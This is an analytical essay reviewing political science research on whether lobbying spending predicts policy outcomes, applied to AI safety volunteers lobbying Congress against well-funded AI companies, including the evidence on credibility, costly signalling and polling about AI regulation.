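The campaign to abolish the federal telephone tax had almost every advantage. The 3 per cent tax dated from 1898, when telephones were a luxury and the government needed money for the Spanish-American War. Early in 1999 a large telecommunications company and two trade associations asked a junior member of the House to lead the repeal effort. Nearly 100 organisations supported the campaign, including consumer groups and groups representing Mexican Americans, who reported some of the highest long-distance bills. The companies paid for the whole campaign and hired a lobbyist who had been President Clinton's White House counsel, and nobody organised against them.

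The House passed the repeal bill on 25 May 2000 with only two votes against it. Senate leaders had other priorities and postponed it until the session was nearly over. In October supporters tried to attach the repeal to a spending bill, but Clinton vetoed that bill for other reasons. By the time the next Congress met, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was disappearing, and the repeal died in committee.

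Six years later, the Internal Revenue Service stopped collecting the tax on long-distance and wireless services, after several courts had ruled that it could not legally apply to long-distance calls as companies then billed them. The study counts the campaign as a failure because this happened after the study period ended. Baumgartner and colleagues list six issues that changed significantly after the four years they studied, including the telephone tax, bankruptcy reform and class action reform. Lenders had long wanted the bankruptcy changes, and business groups had wanted limits on class actions, so a longer study might have found a somewhat stronger link between money and success.

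The telephone tax shows that money can't guarantee time on the Senate's calendar. But the campaign had no opponents, so it doesn't show that a poorer side can beat a richer one. The banks' dispute with the credit unions is better evidence of that. Credit unions are non-profit institutions that offer banking services to people with something in common, such as an employer. Banks see them as rivals and want strict rules on who may join. The dispute returned to Congress in 1999, when credit unions were merging, opening branches and asking for looser rules.

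The American Bankers Association had many lobbyists, a large political action committee and contacts in every congressional district. The credit unions had a small-town image and a federal regulator whose main job was to keep them financially sound. One bank lobbyist said his organisation had given up on persuading the public and turned to newspaper editorial boards. That failed too, "because no one wants to tax mom and pop". The banks made progress only in the courts, but rulings in their favour sent the question back to Congress, where the credit unions tended to win.

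Volunteers live in the districts they lobby, so they can match the credit unions' local appeal. But credit unions were an established industry, and PauseAI US has nothing like their regulator.

ACT UP, an AIDS protest group, is a closer parallel. It had no lobbyists, made no campaign contributions and said on its website that it had no paid staff. It was one of many citizen groups that wanted to let companies make generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying the original manufacturer a licensing fee. Their main opponent was PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association and one of the richest organisations in the study. The drug companies' side was richer, but PhRMA had few organisational allies on this issue, so the gap between the two sides was much smaller than the gap between PhRMA and ACT UP. Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill, but President Clinton then put it into effect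 by executive order.

Rich and poor organisations in the sample often allied with each other, and the correlation between an organisation's resources and those of its allies never exceeded 0.31. In one campaign for more federal funding of AIDS drugs, each pharmaceutical company contributed $5,000 to the lobbying costs and each activist group contributed $500. The campaign won the increase. For an AI bill, too, the useful comparison is between the combined resources of its supporters and those of its opponents.

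### Allies in government, and money relative to the other side

Support from inside government predicted success better than money did. Sides with more committee leaders and senior agency officials among their active supporters did better, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.18, three of the four statistically significant. But when sides were compared within each issue, the side with more of these allies won 56 per cent of the time, which was not a significant difference. If that test could miss the effect of committee leaders, it could also have missed an effect of money.

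Ordinary members of Congress and lower-level officials were less useful allies. The manuscript's text describes them as helpful in the first two years, but the correlation in its table is −0.14. The correlation may be negative because sides that want a new law collect more sponsors than sides that want to block one, and most new proposals fail. The finding is still discouraging for volunteers, whose own representative may not sit on the relevant committee.

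The president mattered most. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that a side defending existing law had an 88 per cent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 per cent chance if it was. For a side seeking change, active opposition from the administration reduced the chance of success from 24 to 6 per cent. The administration took part in only about a third of the issues. When it takes a position on an AI bill, that position probably predicts the result better than either side's lobbying budget.

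The same statistical models did show an effect of money when they compared each side's resources with its opponents' and controlled for the administration's position and other factors. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles of relative resources, the chance of success after two years rose from 76 to 94 per cent for defenders of existing law and from 17 to 32 per cent for challengers. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

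These estimates cast doubt on the claim that resources hardly matter, since a rise from 17 to 32 per cent nearly doubles a challenger's chances. Volunteers who ask for a new AI law are challengers, and a company that opposes the law has the easier task of defending the status quo. In disputes over federal preemption, the industry is the challenger, because it is asking Congress to override state laws while the volunteers want Congress to do nothing.

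Large gaps between the sides were rare. Only 19 issues had one, and the results depended on which side was richer:

- The side seeking change was much richer on twelve issues, and policy changed on five of them. That is 42 per cent, almost exactly the rate for the whole sample.
- The side defending existing law was much richer on seven issues, and it prevented change on six of them.

The paper concludes that the richer side tends to win when the gap is large. With so few cases the pattern could be chance, but it fits the narrower claim that money helps more in stopping laws than in passing them. If that claim is true, people who want Congress to regulate a rich industry are at a disadvantage.

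### What other studies have found

Research on campaign contributions had already produced weak results. In 2003 Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed almost 40 studies of whether contributions affect votes in Congress. In three out of four instances, according to a post on the political science site Good Authority, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. The review doesn't show that contributions never matter, however. If they had no effect, only about one test in forty should show a significant result in the donor's favour, but about a quarter did. Some of the excess may come from donors who give to legislators already on their side.

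The post's author also asked lobbyists to rank their tactics by importance, and they put campaign contributions near the bottom. The author's best guess was that a contribution makes it a little easier to get a meeting, which still leaves many steps before a bill becomes law.

McKay's *For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy* summarises a 2012 study that used a survey of nearly 800 lobbyists. Each discussed up to five proposals, which gave more than 3,000 observations. McKay measured success by the lobbyist's own assessment, by the average assessment of everyone working for the same goal, and by whether the proposal became law. An organisation's income, membership and political action committee size did not predict success. Business lobbyists were no more likely to win than lobbyists for public interest groups, although they believed they were more successful.

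Some things that money can pay for were associated with success. Organisations with more money were more likely to contact Congress and federal agencies and to lobby in more venues, which could also include the courts and appeals to the public. Lobbyists who did these things won more often, as did those with former colleagues in Congress or the White House. Sending more lobbyists to work on an issue made no difference, which suggests that Alphabet's 111 lobbyists may not be much more effective than a smaller team. McKay says in one passage that a lobbyist's weekly hours do not affect success, but later lists longer hours among the things linked to it.

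The survey's 3,000 observations cover only 77 issues, fewer than the 98-issue study, and everyone who worked for the same proposal shared the same outcome. McKay's results therefore support the earlier finding but do little to settle whether the richer side has a 60/40 advantage.

The answer also depends on how researchers define success. In *Lobbying Influence*, Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) got usable survey answers from 312 organisations that had taken part in official consultations on Swiss energy policy. They asked for each organisation's annual budget for political purposes, which is a better measure than total assets or staff. They compared this budget with three measures of influence: how influential the organisation thought it was, how often other organisations named it as influential, and how often parliament's decisions matched what it had asked for.

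Organisations with larger political budgets thought they were more influential, and others agreed, but parliament's decisions matched their requests less often. This does not mean that spending hurt them, because an organisation may spend more when it expects to lose, and it can have real influence by making a bad result less bad. Reputation is also a flawed measure of influence, since an expensive advertising campaign is easy to notice even if it changes nothing.

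Another weakness in the measure of parliament's decisions is that 18 of its 44 policy questions come from a consultation on a climate law that Swiss voters rejected in a 2021 referendum. An organisation could therefore count as having got its way on a provision that never took effect.

Oeri and colleagues also found a similar split in their review of earlier research, including work on the European Union. Studies that compare policy with what organisations asked for, such as Mahoney (2007) and Junk (2019), mostly found that resources had no notable effect. Stevens and De Bruycker (2020) instead asked lobbyists about their own and others' influence in the European Union, and found that richer organisations had more.

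Klüver's 2013 study of European Union lobbying measured an organisation's own economic power separately from that of its whole side. Organisations on a more economically powerful side were more likely to get what they wanted, but those with more economic power of their own were less likely to. If the same holds in the United States, a volunteer group's small budget might not hurt its chances much, as long as some of its allies have money.

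## Could money matter more than the correlations show?

The weak link between lobbying money and results suggests a tempting argument:

1. Spending on lobbying barely predicts who wins.
2. So the industry's money gives it little advantage.
3. So volunteers can compete with the industry.

The research supports the first statement fairly well, but the second does not follow from it. A correlation shows whether richer sides win more often than poorer ones. Measuring how much money helps would require knowing how often the same side would have won with less to spend. The third statement also depends on volunteers resembling the poorer organisations in the research, many of which employed lobbyists and had rich allies.

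### How spending can work without showing

Suppose a side would have a 30 per cent chance of winning an issue without lobbying. It spends four units of money, and each unit adds five percentage points, so its chance rises to 50 per cent. Over a hundred such issues, it wins about fifty. Someone who saw only the results would conclude that this rich side does no better than chance, although its money won about twenty issues it would otherwise have lost.

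Suppose that on another hundred issues, a different side starts with a 50 per cent chance, spends nothing, and also wins about fifty. Across all two hundred issues, spending and success are uncorrelated because the money went to the issues with the worst prospects. The results would be the same if both sides had started at 50 per cent and the spending had had no effect. Telling the two cases apart requires an estimate of each side's chance without lobbying, which disclosure reports do not contain.

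Interest groups sometimes spend like this. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, built a model of lobbying in which supporters of a policy are more likely to lobby for it when its chances are poor. Kang notes that Baumgartner and colleagues heard something similar in interviews for their 98-issue study. When a proposal had little chance, its supporters were active and its opponents often saw no need to respond.

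Selection can bias the correlations upwards as well as downwards. De Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, point out that only about 10 per cent of firms lobby. If the rest don't lobby because they expect to gain nothing, a study of the firms that do will exaggerate what lobbying could do for a typical firm.

Money also tends to attract opposing money. In *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, a presentation to students, Baumgartner (2008) reported a correlation of 0.44 between the resources of those who wanted change and the resources of those who defended existing law, across 80 of the study's issues. If each camp's spending moves the chance of change by 20 percentage points in opposite directions, the effects cancel and lobbying looks useless, yet either camp would lose 20 points by stopping. A group with no money and no rich allies has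 no way to cancel its opponents' 20 points.

Baumgartner's own explanation for the weak correlations is that existing law already reflects past power. The presentation assumes, for the sake of argument, that

policy = power + chance.

Any change in policy therefore equals the change in power plus chance. The balance of power hardly changes over a few years, so changes in policy look random even though, by assumption, power determines policy. An industry that wanted a tax exemption and had the power to get it probably got it long ago. A study that follows new proposals for four years will not count that exemption as a win, however much it is worth.

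Some lobbying wins never appear in the data. In their review *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (2019), Bombardini and Trebbi note that companies often want to stop a proposal, and that the law doesn't visibly change when they succeed. If a legislator decides not to introduce a bill because an industry would fight it, researchers don't even have a failed bill to count.

Measures of lobbying success can also miss details of a bill's text. In 2008 a House energy bill failed, but Congress moved its extension of a solar tax credit into the law that rescued the banks. A researcher who counted bills would record a defeat for the solar companies, even though they got their tax credit. Kang found that 87 of the 440 failed bills in the energy study contained policies that Congress later enacted. The 98-issue study's scores reduce this problem by allowing for partial success, but they do not measure how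 much a clause was worth to the company that asked for it.

### Studies that try to isolate the effect

Kang tried to estimate the missing figure, a policy's chance of enactment without lobbying, for 538 energy policies before Congress in 2007 and 2008. Each policy was a distinct proposal in one or more of 445 bills, and Kang tracked the policies from bill to bill by comparing the wording of sections. Congress enacted 45 of the policies. Kang grouped the leading energy companies and trade associations into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables.

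The disclosure reports showed which policies each coalition lobbied on but not how much it spent on each. Kang therefore assumed that a coalition keeps spending on a policy until another dollar brings an expected gain of only one dollar. Kang then used this assumption and the coalitions' actual behaviour to estimate the starting chances, the effect of money and the value of each policy.

On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by 0.054 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.021 to 0.415. That is far smaller than the 20 points in the invented example. Opposing lobbies explain only part of why the average effect is so small, because about 20 per cent of their effects cancelled out when both sides lobbied.

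Yet Kang estimated that lobbying returned between 137 and 152 per cent on the money spent. Both results can hold because a policy can be worth so much to the companies it affects. The average policy was worth about $802 million to the coal coalition, so improving its chance of success by 0.054 percentage points would be worth about $433,000, compared with the $292,000 or so it spent on each policy it lobbied on. Lobbying can therefore be a good investment for a company even if it hardly ever changes what Congress does. Volunteers care about what Congress does, so this result supports the tempting argument more than it undermines it.

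There are reasons not to rely too heavily on Kang's model. Bombardini and Trebbi suspect that it is wrong somewhere, because it implies that spending has so little effect on a policy's odds of enactment and that the policies are so valuable. It also predicts that Congress would have enacted about 5 per cent of the policies on which none of the coalitions lobbied, when Congress enacted none. Kang's estimates apply only after someone has introduced a policy, and Kang warns that the groups' mere presence in Washington may keep other policies off the agenda. The model also leaves out environmental groups, so it cannot show how citizens fare against an industry.

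#### Universities and cities

Lobbying by universities is easier to study because its results can be measured in dollars. In a study that both reviews describe, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) examined earmarks, the sums that members of Congress reserve for particular recipients, between 1997 and 1999. Just comparing universities' lobbying with the earmarks they received would be misleading, since a university might lobby more because it expected an earmark.

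The researchers therefore used differences in overhead rates, the share of a grant that a university may keep for its general costs. A higher rate makes grants more valuable and so encourages lobbying. Universities negotiate these rates with government agencies, not with the members of Congress who hand out earmarks, so the rates should affect earmarks only through lobbying.

An extra dollar of lobbying brought in between $4.52 and $5.24 for a university whose representative or senator sat on an appropriations committee. Other universities got back roughly what they spent, and De Figueiredo and Richter say this effect was not statistically significant. Money therefore helped most where a university already had an advantage it could not buy in the form of a local member on the right committee.

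The size of such returns is uncertain, and even accounts of the same research differ. Bombardini and Trebbi report that American cities gained about $1.02 in earmarks for each dollar of lobbying. Lerner (2020), in *Informational Lobbying*, a review for people interested in lobbying for altruistic causes, reports that 10 per cent more lobbying was associated with 10 per cent more in earmarks. Cities spent about $20,000 on lobbying on average and received about $1 million in earmarks, so on that reading a dollar brought in about $50.

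#### Corporate taxes

*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) used data on all American firms that publish financial statements. It found that a firm that raised its lobbying spending by 1 per cent paid an effective tax rate between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points lower the next year. The effective rate is the share of profits that a firm pays in tax, so it reflects small provisions that a count of bills would miss.

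The researchers compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything about the firm that stays constant. They also checked whether firms that choose to lobby differ from those that do not. De Figueiredo and Richter, one of whom worked on the tax study, concede that this cannot rule out the possibility that firms lobby more just when a tax cut is achievable.

The estimate is also too large to apply beyond very small changes. If it did, 20 per cent more lobbying would cut a firm's tax rate by 10 to 32 percentage points, when the top federal rate was 35 per cent. Even a much smaller effect would matter, but it might not carry over to AI safety bills. A tax provision that helps one firm may attract little notice and no organised opposition, and Lerner's review finds broad agreement that lobbying works better on issues the public does not follow.

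#### Personal connections

Companies also pay for lobbyists who know people in Congress. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had been Senate aides, comparing those whose senator left the Senate with those whose senator stayed. According to Bombardini and Trebbi, losing the senator caused a lasting 24 per cent drop in a lobbyist's revenue, and the drop was larger if the senator had sat on a powerful committee. The 2012 study found no significant drop for former House aides.

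The comparison assumes that a senator's departure has nothing to do with the lobbyist's prospects. That may be wrong, because senators sometimes retire when their party is doing badly, which could hurt the lobbyist even if the senator stayed.

Bombardini, Trebbi and Marianne Bertrand also found that when politicians change committees, lobbyists who know them tend to follow them onto new subjects. A lobbyist who offered only expertise would stay with the subject. But clients pay for expertise too, and specialists were more likely than other lobbyists to deal with politicians of both parties.

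These studies measure what clients will pay for a connection, not its effect on a bill, and a client may be paying for a meeting that changes nothing. Share prices have a similar limitation. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms* looks at the 2007 law that tightened the rules for lobbyists and finds that shares in firms that lobby did worse than expected, by 0.7 per cent over three days and 1.4 per cent over 21. Investors apparently thought lobbying was worth something, but they may have been wrong about how much.

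### Why the opponent of a new law has the advantage

A bill has to pass every stage to become law, so opponents need to stop it only once. Suppose there are six independent stages and the bill has an 80 per cent chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. An opponent who halves the chance at one stage cuts the total to 13 per cent, while a supporter who makes one stage certain raises it only to 33 per cent.

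In practice the stages are not independent, because a bill with strong backing in committee probably has strong backing elsewhere. But Kang's data fit the pattern, since 387 of the 538 energy policies never reached the floor of either chamber.

Kang, drawing on Baumgartner and colleagues, gives two further reasons. Legislators have little attention to spare, so supporters struggle to get a proposal considered. Opponents also have an easy argument, because nobody can be sure what a new law will do. A company can tell a legislative assistant that a rule might drive research abroad, which the assistant may find hard to disprove. Volunteers who predict a catastrophe from AI also make an uncertain claim, but unlike the company, they need Congress to act.

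Anyone who defends existing law has this advantage, rich or poor, so it is not in itself an effect of money. It is harder to establish whether money also has more effect when spent against a policy than for it. In Kang's main model, $3 million spent in the most favourable circumstances would raise a policy's chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points or lower it by 1.19. But the confidence interval for the second figure includes zero, and the gap disappears when Kang uses a different formula for how money affects the odds.

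The American climate bill of 2009, known as Waxman-Markey, provides separate evidence. An abstract published by EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, describes how Ashwin Rode and other researchers used a prediction market to estimate how much each firm would gain or lose from the bill. They found that firms with more at stake spent more on lobbying about it. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, lobbying by firms that stood to lose was significantly more effective than lobbying by firms that stood to gain.

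This is only one bill, but it was a prominent attempt to regulate powerful industries, and in that respect it resembles a frontier AI bill more than a university earmark does. After reviewing the wider research, Lerner was 70 per cent confident that a dollar spent opposing a proposal has more effect than a dollar spent supporting one.

### Do organised interests get their way more often than citizens?

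Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a more pessimistic conclusion than the 98-issue study. They compared what the government did on 1,779 policy issues over some thirty years with what average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups wanted (Northwestern University, 2014). They then estimated the influence of each group while holding the others constant.

Bashir (2015), in a critique, quotes their main finding that business groups and economic elites have "substantial independent impacts", while average citizens and mass-based interest groups have little or no independent impact. If that is correct, a volunteer organisation cannot expect to succeed just by recruiting more members.

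Critics have mostly attacked the comparison between average and affluent citizens. The two groups usually want the same things, which makes it hard for a statistical model to separate their influence. Bashir argued that Gilens and Page's model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Bashir also found that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens got what they wanted about as often as the affluent did.

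Gilens and Page argue that getting what one wants does not prove influence, because average citizens may win only when richer people happen to agree with them. This is a good answer to the point that policy often matches public opinion, but a weaker one to Bashir's count, which concerns the cases where the two groups disagreed.

These criticisms weaken the finding about interest groups less, but it has its own problems. Gilens and Page recorded the positions of about 30 leading interest groups, chosen by reputation, and of the ten industries that lobbied most, but they did not measure money. If a group is reputed to be powerful because it often wins, its positions will naturally predict results. A membership organisation famous enough to make the list is also a national institution with a professional staff, so its record is weak evidence about fifty local groups of volunteers.

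Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* tries to reconcile Gilens and Page with the 98-issue study by Baumgartner and colleagues. It argues that more than 10,000 organisations have lobbyists in Washington, so only those with a large and permanent presence can get much done. Gilens and Page looked at these organisations, while Baumgartner and colleagues also included the rest.

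Business lobbying does have a top tier of spenders. The hundred businesses and trade associations that spent the most accounted for between 37 and 48 per cent of all business lobbying spending from 1998 to 2012, and by the end of that period 91 per cent of them stayed in the top hundred from one year to the next. The spending needed to make the top hundred peaked at $4.93 million in 2009, at least five times what it took to join the hundred biggest spenders outside business. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spend well over $4.93 million a year.

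But these organisations could stay at the top without winning, and one result in Baumgartner's presentation counts against the theory. For each side, the researchers counted how many members appeared in *Fortune* magazine's Power 25, a ranking of Washington's most influential lobbies. That number had a correlation of −0.02 with the side's success. If a few famous groups generally got their way, their sides should have won more often.

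The theory may still be right about existing law. If the top groups won their main battles decades ago, they could benefit greatly from current policy yet do no better than others in new disputes. This is Baumgartner's explanation, and four years of data are not enough to test it.

### Does the 98-issue result apply to AI?

AI differs from most of the 98 issues in ways that affect each of these explanations. One difference is that the interests are new. Baumgartner's formula predicts random changes only while the balance of power stays the same, and according to the presentation, new interests should change policy as they mobilise over the long term. AI developers began lobbying only a few years ago, and the AI safety movement has also grown quickly, from much less funding. So money might influence the first AI laws more than it influenced disputes among lobbies that had fought each other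 for decades.

Public attention may help the volunteers. Lerner summarises an argument by the political scientist David Lowery that researchers tend to study large, controversial issues, where public opinion limits what lobbyists can do. If so, a company's money would have more influence on a definition in an obscure amendment, which few constituents will read, than on a well-publicised vote on AI safety.

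Lerner suggests that people who lobby for altruistic causes should look for valuable policies that no organised group opposes, since a small effort may then be enough. Many AI safety proposals do face organised opposition. Lerner also discusses a 2002 review by Burstein and Linton, who found that measures of an organisation's resources affected policy in 45 per cent of the tests they collected. The figure was 65 per cent when the measures covered the organisation's activities as well as its resources. A poor group that works skilfully may therefore still have some influence, though the review combined many kinds of organisation and did not report results for volunteers separately.

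Alliances are a bigger problem for this argument. Baumgartner points out that when rich and poor organisations are on the same side, an organisation's resources cannot predict its success, however much the side's combined money achieved. If a poor charity and a rich company win together, the charity appears in the data as a poor organisation that won, even if the company did most of the lobbying.

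The 98-issue study is therefore weak evidence about volunteers who act alone. It is somewhat encouraging for volunteers who support a bill alongside Anthropic or a well-funded safety group, because their side may have enough money to offset part of what the other side spends. No AI company is likely to support the treaty that PauseAI US wants. Few sides in the study both lacked rich members and faced opponents with so much to lose, so the study's average result is a poor guide to the treaty's chances.

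## What makes a constituent credible to a legislator?

A legislative assistant may believe a visitor on one subject but not on another. When a visitor wants a vote on an AI bill, the assistant has to judge how much the visitor knows about what voters want, whether the visitor has money at stake, and how well the visitor understands the technology.

Volunteers are credible about what voters want, at least when they speak for themselves, because constituents know best whether a legislator's vote on AI will affect their own. Most volunteers also have no financial stake in the bill, while a company lobbyist's client usually does. Many Americans suspect the companies' motives. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 43 per cent said that companies draft AI rules mainly to benefit themselves, and 9 per cent said that such rules mainly protect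 the public. A volunteer with no stake is more likely to be sincere, but can still be wrong.

A company's lobbyist has the advantage on technical facts because the company's engineers know how its models work and what a testing rule would cost. But the company can choose which facts to mention, so a careful legislative assistant will want to check them with someone else. Volunteers mostly rely on the scientists they cite for technical expertise.

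An AI researcher who lives in the district can be credible on all three subjects, especially one who works at a university without AI company funding. A researcher at an AI company has the knowledge and the vote, but also a salary that depends on the industry. That salary makes the researcher more believable when arguing for rules that would cost the employer money. The MIRI specialist who visited Representative Escobar's office for an absent constituent had the knowledge but no vote in El Paso. A local group without its own researcher can get much of the same effect by bringing a specialist and a constituent together to the meeting.

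Butler (2014) found that municipal politicians discounted messages from people who seemed to have low social status because they assumed that such people knew less about the issue. A constituent who seems ignorant of the facts can therefore also lose credibility on what voters want.

### Why an office learns more from a visit than from a form email

An action is a costly signal if people who lack some quality would rarely find it worth the cost, so that anyone who takes the action probably has the quality. Here the quality is caring strongly about AI. The reasoning goes as follows:

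1. An office wants to know which constituents care enough about AI for it to affect their vote. Anyone can claim to care, so the claim alone is weak evidence.
2. Contacting the office takes time, and people do it only if the issue matters more to them than the time.
3. A form email takes a minute, so many people who care only a little will send one. A visit can take half a day, and very few of those people will make one.
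4. The average visitor therefore cares more than the average sender of a form email.

The difference can be large. Suppose 50 of 1,000 constituents are strongly concerned about AI and the other 950 are mildly concerned.

| Way of making contact | Strongly concerned people who do it | Mildly concerned people who do it | Share who are strongly concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form email | 30 | 95 | 24% |
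| Personal letter | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Visit | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Strongly concerned people made ten of the 11 visits but sent only 30 of the 125 form emails, so a visit is much better evidence of strong concern than a form email. An office that ignored its email would still miss most of these people, but it can't tell which 30 emails are theirs.

The argument also depends on a visit being about equally hard for everyone. A retired person who lives near the district office gives up less than a nurse who would have to swap a shift, so the nurse's absence doesn't show that she cares less. A visit is also a weaker signal when someone else does the work or pays for the time. PauseAI US booked the meetings and wrote the scripts for its April conference, which saved volunteers much of the work but still took their time. An employee who visits during paid hours gives up almost nothing. A lobbyist's visit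 mainly shows that a client thinks the bill is worth the fee.

Visitors and letter writers also tend to reach different people. An entry-level staff assistant often supervises the mail, according to *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, while a visitor usually meets a legislative assistant. Staff say in surveys that visits carry a lot of weight.

What the office learns from a visit is how much one person cares, and not how many others agree.

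### How well do staff know what constituents want?

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports that more than 80 per cent of the senior congressional staff surveyed said constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important in shaping their advice to the member. The paper also tests whether staff knew what those opinions were.

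In August 2016, researchers surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, and 101 people from 91 offices answered, a response rate of just under 10 per cent. The staff guessed what share of people in their district or state supported each of five policies: background checks on gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, spending on infrastructure, and a higher minimum wage. The researchers compared these guesses with estimates of local opinion derived from large national surveys.

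Staff guessed poorly at opinion in their own districts. Support for background checks was between 73 and 95 per cent in every district, but 91 per cent of staff underestimated it in their own, and 78 per cent underestimated support for carbon limits. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it. Some of the apparent error comes from the estimates of local opinion that the guesses were compared with. On carbon limits, those estimates can be off by about seven points, but 72 per cent of staff were off by more than that.

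Staff who had worked in Congress longer were no more accurate at estimating constituents' opinions, and neither, in general, were staff whose bosses risked losing an election. Republican staff in close races did somewhat better on background checks, but even those who expected to win by only two points were wrong by about 43 points. Staff also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. The average errors of staff who supported a policy and staff who opposed it differed by 17 to 36 points, depending on the policy.

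Staff also tended to make larger errors when they relied more on business and conservative groups relative to unions and environmental and gun control groups. The same was true of staff whose member got a larger share of campaign money from the affected industries, and of staff from places where unions were weak.

These are correlations, and the choice of issues may explain part of them. The business groups in the survey mostly took conservative positions, while the public leaned liberal on most of the five policies. Staff who heard mainly from liberal groups may have guessed better only because those groups agreed with the majority. On issues where the public is more conservative, the pattern might be reversed.

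Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues therefore added two experiments. One gave staff a list of statements and asked only how many were true of them, so that nobody had to admit to any particular one. Half of the staff saw an extra statement, which said they had developed a new perspective on a policy after speaking with a group that had contributed to the member's campaign. By comparing the two halves' counts, the researchers estimated that 45 per cent of staff agreed with the extra statement. There were so few respondents that the margin of error runs from none of the staff to nearly all of them. Developing a new perspective also doesn't necessarily mean changing position on the policy.

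The other experiment is more relevant to volunteers. Staff imagined that their office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill, and rated how representative the letters were of constituents' opinions. Among staff who imagined letters from employees of a large local company, 62 per cent called them very or somewhat representative, compared with 34 per cent for letters from people described simply as constituents and 29 per cent for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Each kind of letter was rated by 17 to 36 staff, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the employees and the citizens' group. The differences were smaller and less certain when the researchers asked whether staff would mention the letters to the member or use them in their advice.

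If the result holds for meetings, a volunteer who begins with "I'm from PauseAI US" may seem less typical of the district than one who begins by naming their town. Hiding the affiliation would be a bad way to gain that advantage, because an assistant who discovered it would have reason to doubt everything else the volunteer said.

The survey is ten years old and did not cover AI, but its findings suggest a gap in staff's knowledge that volunteers could fill. But offices already log the calls, emails and letters they receive, and some staff told the researchers that they review the leading subjects with the member every week. Staff still misjudged public opinion, possibly in part because of these contacts. Broockman and Skovron (2018) found that state politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were, partly because conservatives contacted them more often. More visits from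 AI safety volunteers would make staff better informed about public opinion only if the volunteers want roughly what other constituents want.

### Whom do the volunteers represent?

Few people contact their member of Congress. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025), testimony to a House committee, the political scientist Michael Neblo reported that 22 per cent of 1,001 adults said they had done so in the past year. People tend to exaggerate their civic activity, so Neblo estimated the true figure at about one in seven. Graduates were more likely to make contact, and most people who did used easy digital methods such as email and online petitions.

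The average House district has more than half a million eligible voters, so one in seven would still be over 70,000 people a year. Three volunteers in a meeting are a tiny part of that group, which is itself unrepresentative. They are also more unusual than most of its members, because they have read about AI risk, joined or started an organisation, and were free on a weekday.

Constituents who do not contact their representatives may still be dissatisfied. Among people who had not made contact, more than 40 per cent thought members did not care about their concerns, and more than 47 per cent found making contact too difficult or time-consuming. Volunteers may well speak for some of these people, but they need other evidence to show it.

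In a spring 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 per cent of Americans, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Verasight poll, 89 per cent of respondents wanted companies to disclose safety test results for their most powerful systems, the same share wanted independent review before release, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

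A volunteer who asks for federal testing of advanced AI can therefore fairly claim to agree with most of the district, whichever party it votes for. That claim is harder to make for a treaty that halts frontier development, because none of these questions covered one, and people who want safety tests may not want development to stop. The questions also didn't mention drawbacks, such as slower progress or an advantage for China, which an industry lobbyist would bring up.

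Wide support also doesn't make AI a priority. In Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 40 per cent of registered voters polled called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and 37 per cent called it very urgent. But people can call any number of issues urgent when asked about each one separately. When voters had to name the most important issue facing the country in November, about four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues, including health care, immigration and AI.

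In an April survey of senior congressional staff for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 per cent put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms, while 93 per cent included the cost of living. Most voters in the later NBC exit poll called AI and data centres at least a major factor, but staff who rank AI below the cost of living are probably still right.

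Polls show legislators that most voters favour AI regulation, but a member may still conclude that few would punish a legislator for voting against it. A volunteer who visits can show that at least some constituents would notice such a vote. The member's party may also have less influence on this question than usual, because 51 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center in July 2026 that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

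### Who else claims to speak for constituents?

Companies' employees are constituents too. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues quote a telecommunications lobbyist whose team gets workers to write to a member and then mentions the workers in meetings, saying things like "We have 3,500 workers in your district". In the letter experiment, staff from areas with high unemployment were especially likely to consider employees' letters representative. The researchers suggest that staff may also defer to employees because they expect them to know more about policies that affect their firm.

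Three thousand workers are far more constituents than most volunteer groups can bring, and their jobs are a legitimate concern. But the lobbyist needs evidence of what those workers think, just as a volunteer needs evidence of what the district thinks, and workers may feel that they can't refuse when their employer asks them to write. The jobs argument is also stronger for some AI companies than for others. Amazon has warehouses all over the country, while OpenAI and Anthropic employ most of their people in a few cities. Data centres bring the industry to more districts, but in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's poll, 49 per cent of Americans opposed building new ones in their area and 21 per cent were in favour.

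The industry's allies have also paid to recruit citizens. In February, Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, announced that it had more than 500,000 supporters, who were calling congressional offices, signing petitions and sending letters (Axios, *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*, 2026). That would average about 1,150 people per House district.

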